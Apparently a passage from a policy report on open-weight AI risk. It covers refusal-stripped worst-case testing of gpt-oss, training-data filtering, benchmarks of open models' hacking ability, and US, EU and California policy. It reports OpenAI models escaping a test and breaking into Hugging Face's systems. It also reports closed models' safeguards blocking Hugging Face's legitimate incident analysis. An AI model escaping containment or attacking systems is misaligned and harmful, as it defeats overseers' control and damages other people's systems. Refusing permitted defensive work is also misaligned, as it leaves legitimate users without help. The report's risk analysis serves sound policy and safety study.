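Novices may also be the wrong group to study. Chan and colleagues point out that trained users can ask more precise questions and spot errors, and that organised groups can pool skills and equipment. A small percentage gain for a capable group could matter more than a large one for a novice who still fails.

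### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer about to publish a model's weights cannot wait for a trial of how people use them, and it learns little from testing whether the model refuses, since users can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tested gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released it by removing its refusals and training it further to do as well as possible on biology. They assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

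They compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed o3, also without its refusals, and with three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. These were the results on OpenAI's four main biology tests.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against existing open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
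| Finding errors in written procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions about creating threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting real experiments | Lower | Significantly higher |

On four outside tests run with SecureBio, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

The comparison supported release in two ways. The altered gpt-oss was generally no better than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Other open models also already had similar abilities. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier. They say the findings contributed to OpenAI's decision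 to publish the model.

Testing an altered copy was most clearly useful on the questions about creating threats. The ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version exceeded the approximate expert score of 20%.

The researchers did not give the other open models the same extra training as gpt-oss. This should have made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens the case that the added risk was small. But the study may have underestimated the risk, because the training data were incomplete and a determined attacker might find a better method. The tests involved no human volunteers, so the scores may overstate what a beginner could do.

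OpenAI already treated ChatGPT Agent, one of its newer closed systems, as having reached the High level in biology. By NTIA's reasoning about leading indicators, that was a warning about later open models, even though gpt-oss itself had not reached that level. Wallace and colleagues wrote that small open models might eventually reach it too, and advised developers to take cumulative risk into account.

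### Removing dangerous material from training data

The reason to filter a model's training data is that the model cannot easily provide information it never learned. A user can remove a model's refusals with a little further training, but that is not enough to supply the missing knowledge.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on unrelated subjects. The filtering also held up against attempts to restore the knowledge by training on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text. However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when researchers supplied it in the prompt, so an attacker could make up for some of the missing knowledge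 by connecting a model to a search tool.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. The extra computing alone is therefore not a strong reason for a developer not to try it. A bigger uncertainty is whether the results hold for much larger models, which may learn more from whatever the filter misses.

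OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company had cut the biology-related material in several datasets by about half, but the model performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without the same reduction. Halving the material on a subject is a much weaker measure than trying to remove its dangerous parts, so this result does not refute *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues think the success of filtering may depend on how developers do it. They find that it works better for whole scientific domains than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity.

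Specialised biological models are a harder case. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers fine-tuned the model on the kind of data that had been left out and recovered a modest ability that the filtering should have prevented. Anyone who can obtain and use the excluded data can try the same with an open model, so filtering protects best against people who lack that expertise.

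## How quickly open models catch up and how governments have responded

Since NTIA's report, testers have measured how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. They find the earliest closed model that scored about as well as a new open one, then count the time between the two releases.

### The gap in hacking ability

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones on cyberattacks. The paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compares two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed ones.

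The models first attempted 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website. The easiest are suited to someone with a technical job and little security knowledge, while the hardest eight normally require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

AISI then had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it used few such networks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, not because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step.

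Together the tests suggest a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up for them. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, but $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

The closed models in these comparisons all predate April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. Z.ai needed four months to match Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, but matching Mythos is a bigger step and could take longer.

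### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

The next test was Moonshot's Kimi K3, which AISI examined with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot released the weights. The assessment includes scores on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3's score came from intermediate steps. It never reached the most serious step, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, which the leading models managed on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

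K3 did better on the simulated network. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading US models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, against six or seven for the best closed models. The network had no human defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted way in, so this does not show that K3 could break into a well-run company. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once given initial access.

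Three months later Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model solved 81% of the tasks on a hacking test, compared with 33.3% for K3. This was Moonshot's own test, not the one behind the similar 32% figure in the joint assessment. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes it as a set of recent flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a hint and three attempts, and it passes only if it runs code of its choice. K3 did this on a third of Moonshot's tasks and on none of ExploitBench's, so Moonshot's test is probably easier. The 81% therefore does not show that K3.1 Pro has overtaken the closed models that managed 20 out of 41.

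The rise from 33.3% to 81% is still striking because both models took the same test. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training. K3's weights had been public since July, so another well-funded group could in principle have made a similar improvement, and the July assessment would not have revealed it.

Moonshot had also removed cyberattack material from the training data before the open release. A version trained without that step solved 90.5% of the tasks, so the removal lowered the model's score by less than ten percentage points. Moonshot says it aimed to avoid advancing the frontier of hacking ability with an open model, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This amounts to a marginal-risk rule with closed models as the baseline. Under such a rule, the permitted level of danger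 rises whenever a closed model improves, and the comparison doesn't account for the fact that developers can ban users of closed models but not of open ones.

### Why the estimates differ

The research organisation Epoch AI measures how far open models lag in hacking and in general ability separately. In October 2026 it put the hacking gap at six to seven months, according to its findings page, *Open-weight models*. In May it had estimated the general gap at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can handle.

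*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate, using an index that combines many tests. On 3 December the best open model was K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, which accounts for the other 29 days.

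Most of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Open models seem to trail further in hacking than in general ability, and the gap varies even within hacking. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 by 84.5% to 83.8% at finding known flaws but lost by 54.4% to 78.0% on ExploitBench, where the model has to exploit them. Epoch AI's October estimate also rests on GLM-5.3, because Moonshot had not yet announced K3.1 Pro.

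The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was almost twice as wide on private tests as on public ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for public tests. Some of that difference may be measurement error, since private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies whose bugs can lower the scores.

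The evidence is mixed on whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. AISI found that it narrowed in hacking, but Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general ability grew from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

### How much time that leaves

Take Claude Fable 5.2, the closed model that Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 and that led Raschka's ranking in December. If past lags hold, open models will match it at about these times:

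| Estimate | Lag | Open model catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability | about 3 months | February 2027 |
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months | March 2027 |
| AISI, hacking | 4 to 7 months | March to June 2027 |
| Epoch AI, hacking | 6 to 7 months | May to June 2027 |

Legislation is slower than any of these. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, took effect just under a year after it was introduced in January 2025. At that pace, a bill introduced on the day Fable 5.2 came out would take effect in early November 2027, about five months after the last date in the table. The European Union took more than four years from proposing its AI Act to applying the duties on general-purpose models. NTIA's report took nine months, even though it only made recommendations.

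The executive can act quickly enough to respond before open models catch up with a closed one. In 2026, the Trump administration took about two months to turn an order into a testing framework, though a voluntary one. A government that wants to respond in time therefore needs legal powers, testers and thresholds in place before the closed model appears. It can gain a little more time by testing closed models before their release.

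### Whether the low cyber rating of 2024 still holds

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models in automated detection of software flaws as low. That rating no longer describes what the models can do. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks required only one click from the victim.

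There is much less evidence from actual attacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions that researchers at the security company Dream had found "open-source AI agents" in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Such an agent is software that directs a model, and the model may be closed, so the case does not show that open weights made the attack possible.

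Defenders have benefited from open models in at least one well-documented case. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), Hugging Face first asked closed American models to analyse the intrusion, but their safeguards could not distinguish the company from an attacker and blocked the work. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

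Open models now have this capability, but evidence of harm lags behind. The marginal risk of any one release could still be low because of the rising-baseline problem. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, higher than K3.1 Pro, so blocking K3.1 Pro would have denied attackers little.

### American policy since 2023

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025, ending its requirement to report on very large training runs. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, his administration told agencies to encourage open-weight models, partly so that American ones would become the world's standard, and let developers decide whether to release them. It also asked CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks. In effect, the plan kept NTIA's idea of monitoring but without the compulsory reports that would have informed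 it.

Some officials wanted to go further against Chinese models. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List in 2025, which would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked these plans, but K3's launch in July 2026 revived them.

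The argument that followed was only partly about misuse. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* describes officials defending open weights while accusing Moonshot of covertly training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, a technique called distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Moonshot denied the charge, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) cites researcher Nathan Lambert's view that Fable 5 came out too late to have much influence on K3. Whoever is right, distillation is a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is. A rule against it could punish the developer of a harmless copy but not apply to an original model that helps people make weapons.

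On 4 August the White House showed companies its framework for testing models before release. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covered only closed models that were state-of-the-art and posed national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. The next day, Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials were already considering extending it to open models. By 13 August they were preparing to include open models that reached the frontier, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). The administration has not published the framework, so it is hard to tell whether they did. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

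The exemption is easier to defend than it looks, because tests of closed models could still give the early warning that NTIA wanted. But the warning is useful only if officials have decided how to respond to it, and there is no public sign that they have.

The industry evidently still considers the matter open. Dille (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, that the Business Software Alliance was pressing Congress to keep open-weight models available, citing lower costs among other benefits.

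### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

Industry made its main case in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter of 24 July 2026. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that Microsoft organised it and that 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The signatories argued that closed models can also fail or be breached in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They wrote that open weights let many more people find flaws and build safeguards. Just Security notes that they asked for continued access "with proportionate safeguards".

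Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and argued that forbidding legitimate American businesses to use Chinese open models would not stop criminals. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

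Amodei disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, but producing and distributing a defence would take years. He thought testing should settle such questions, though the laboratory trial of novices shows that direct tests can be slow and inconclusive. He did not say what should happen to an open model that fails the tests.

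Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Just Security argues that the company's stance on distillation would hurt its main open competitors. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since a mandatory test could be one of the letter's "proportionate safeguards".

### Rules written in advance

The EU's AI Act uses training compute to decide which open models need closer attention. It exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators, but not from publishing a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or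 not the weights are public.

This rule covers anticipated risks, so it can apply before anyone has been hurt. Its weakness is that it relies on training computation, which does not show whether a model has any knowledge of virology. The threshold is a starting point for judgement, because the European Commission can also apply the rule to models below it, and developers can argue that a model above it is safe.

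California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have been barred from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. They would also have had to be able to shut the model down. This applied only to copies under their control, but open-source advocates still feared liability for what strangers did with the weights.

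Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. His message did not rest on a defence of open weights. He agreed with the bill's author that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so calling the veto a victory for waiting overstates his position.

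A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold but dropped the restriction on release and the shutdown requirement. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law applies to both open and closed models, but developers set their own risk thresholds and may still release their weights.

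### Models from abroad

An American or European rule cannot stop people from downloading a model that a Chinese company has put on the internet. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open models are Chinese. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of the White House framework in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen."

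By Raschka's figures, the best American open model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed models, about three months further behind than Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. If the US government had blocked Ergo, an attacker could have downloaded a better model from Moonshot. Restricting only American open models would therefore do little for security at present, and would push honest users towards Chinese ones. Hedlin argues from the same facts that the United States should instead build safer open models of its own.

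The objection applies less to testing. AISI and CAISI assessed K3 during the eleven days when Moonshot offered the model only through its own services, which gave defenders a warning even though neither government could have stopped the release. Just Security proposes requiring models to pass such tests before they can enter the American market, and notes that China already screens AI services before the public can use them. The requirement would influence companies that want American customers but not criminals who have a copy of the weights.

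The Chinese government could block a Chinese model's release. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because that is in its own interest, and Uren doubts that the government will long tolerate increasingly powerful models with removable safeguards.
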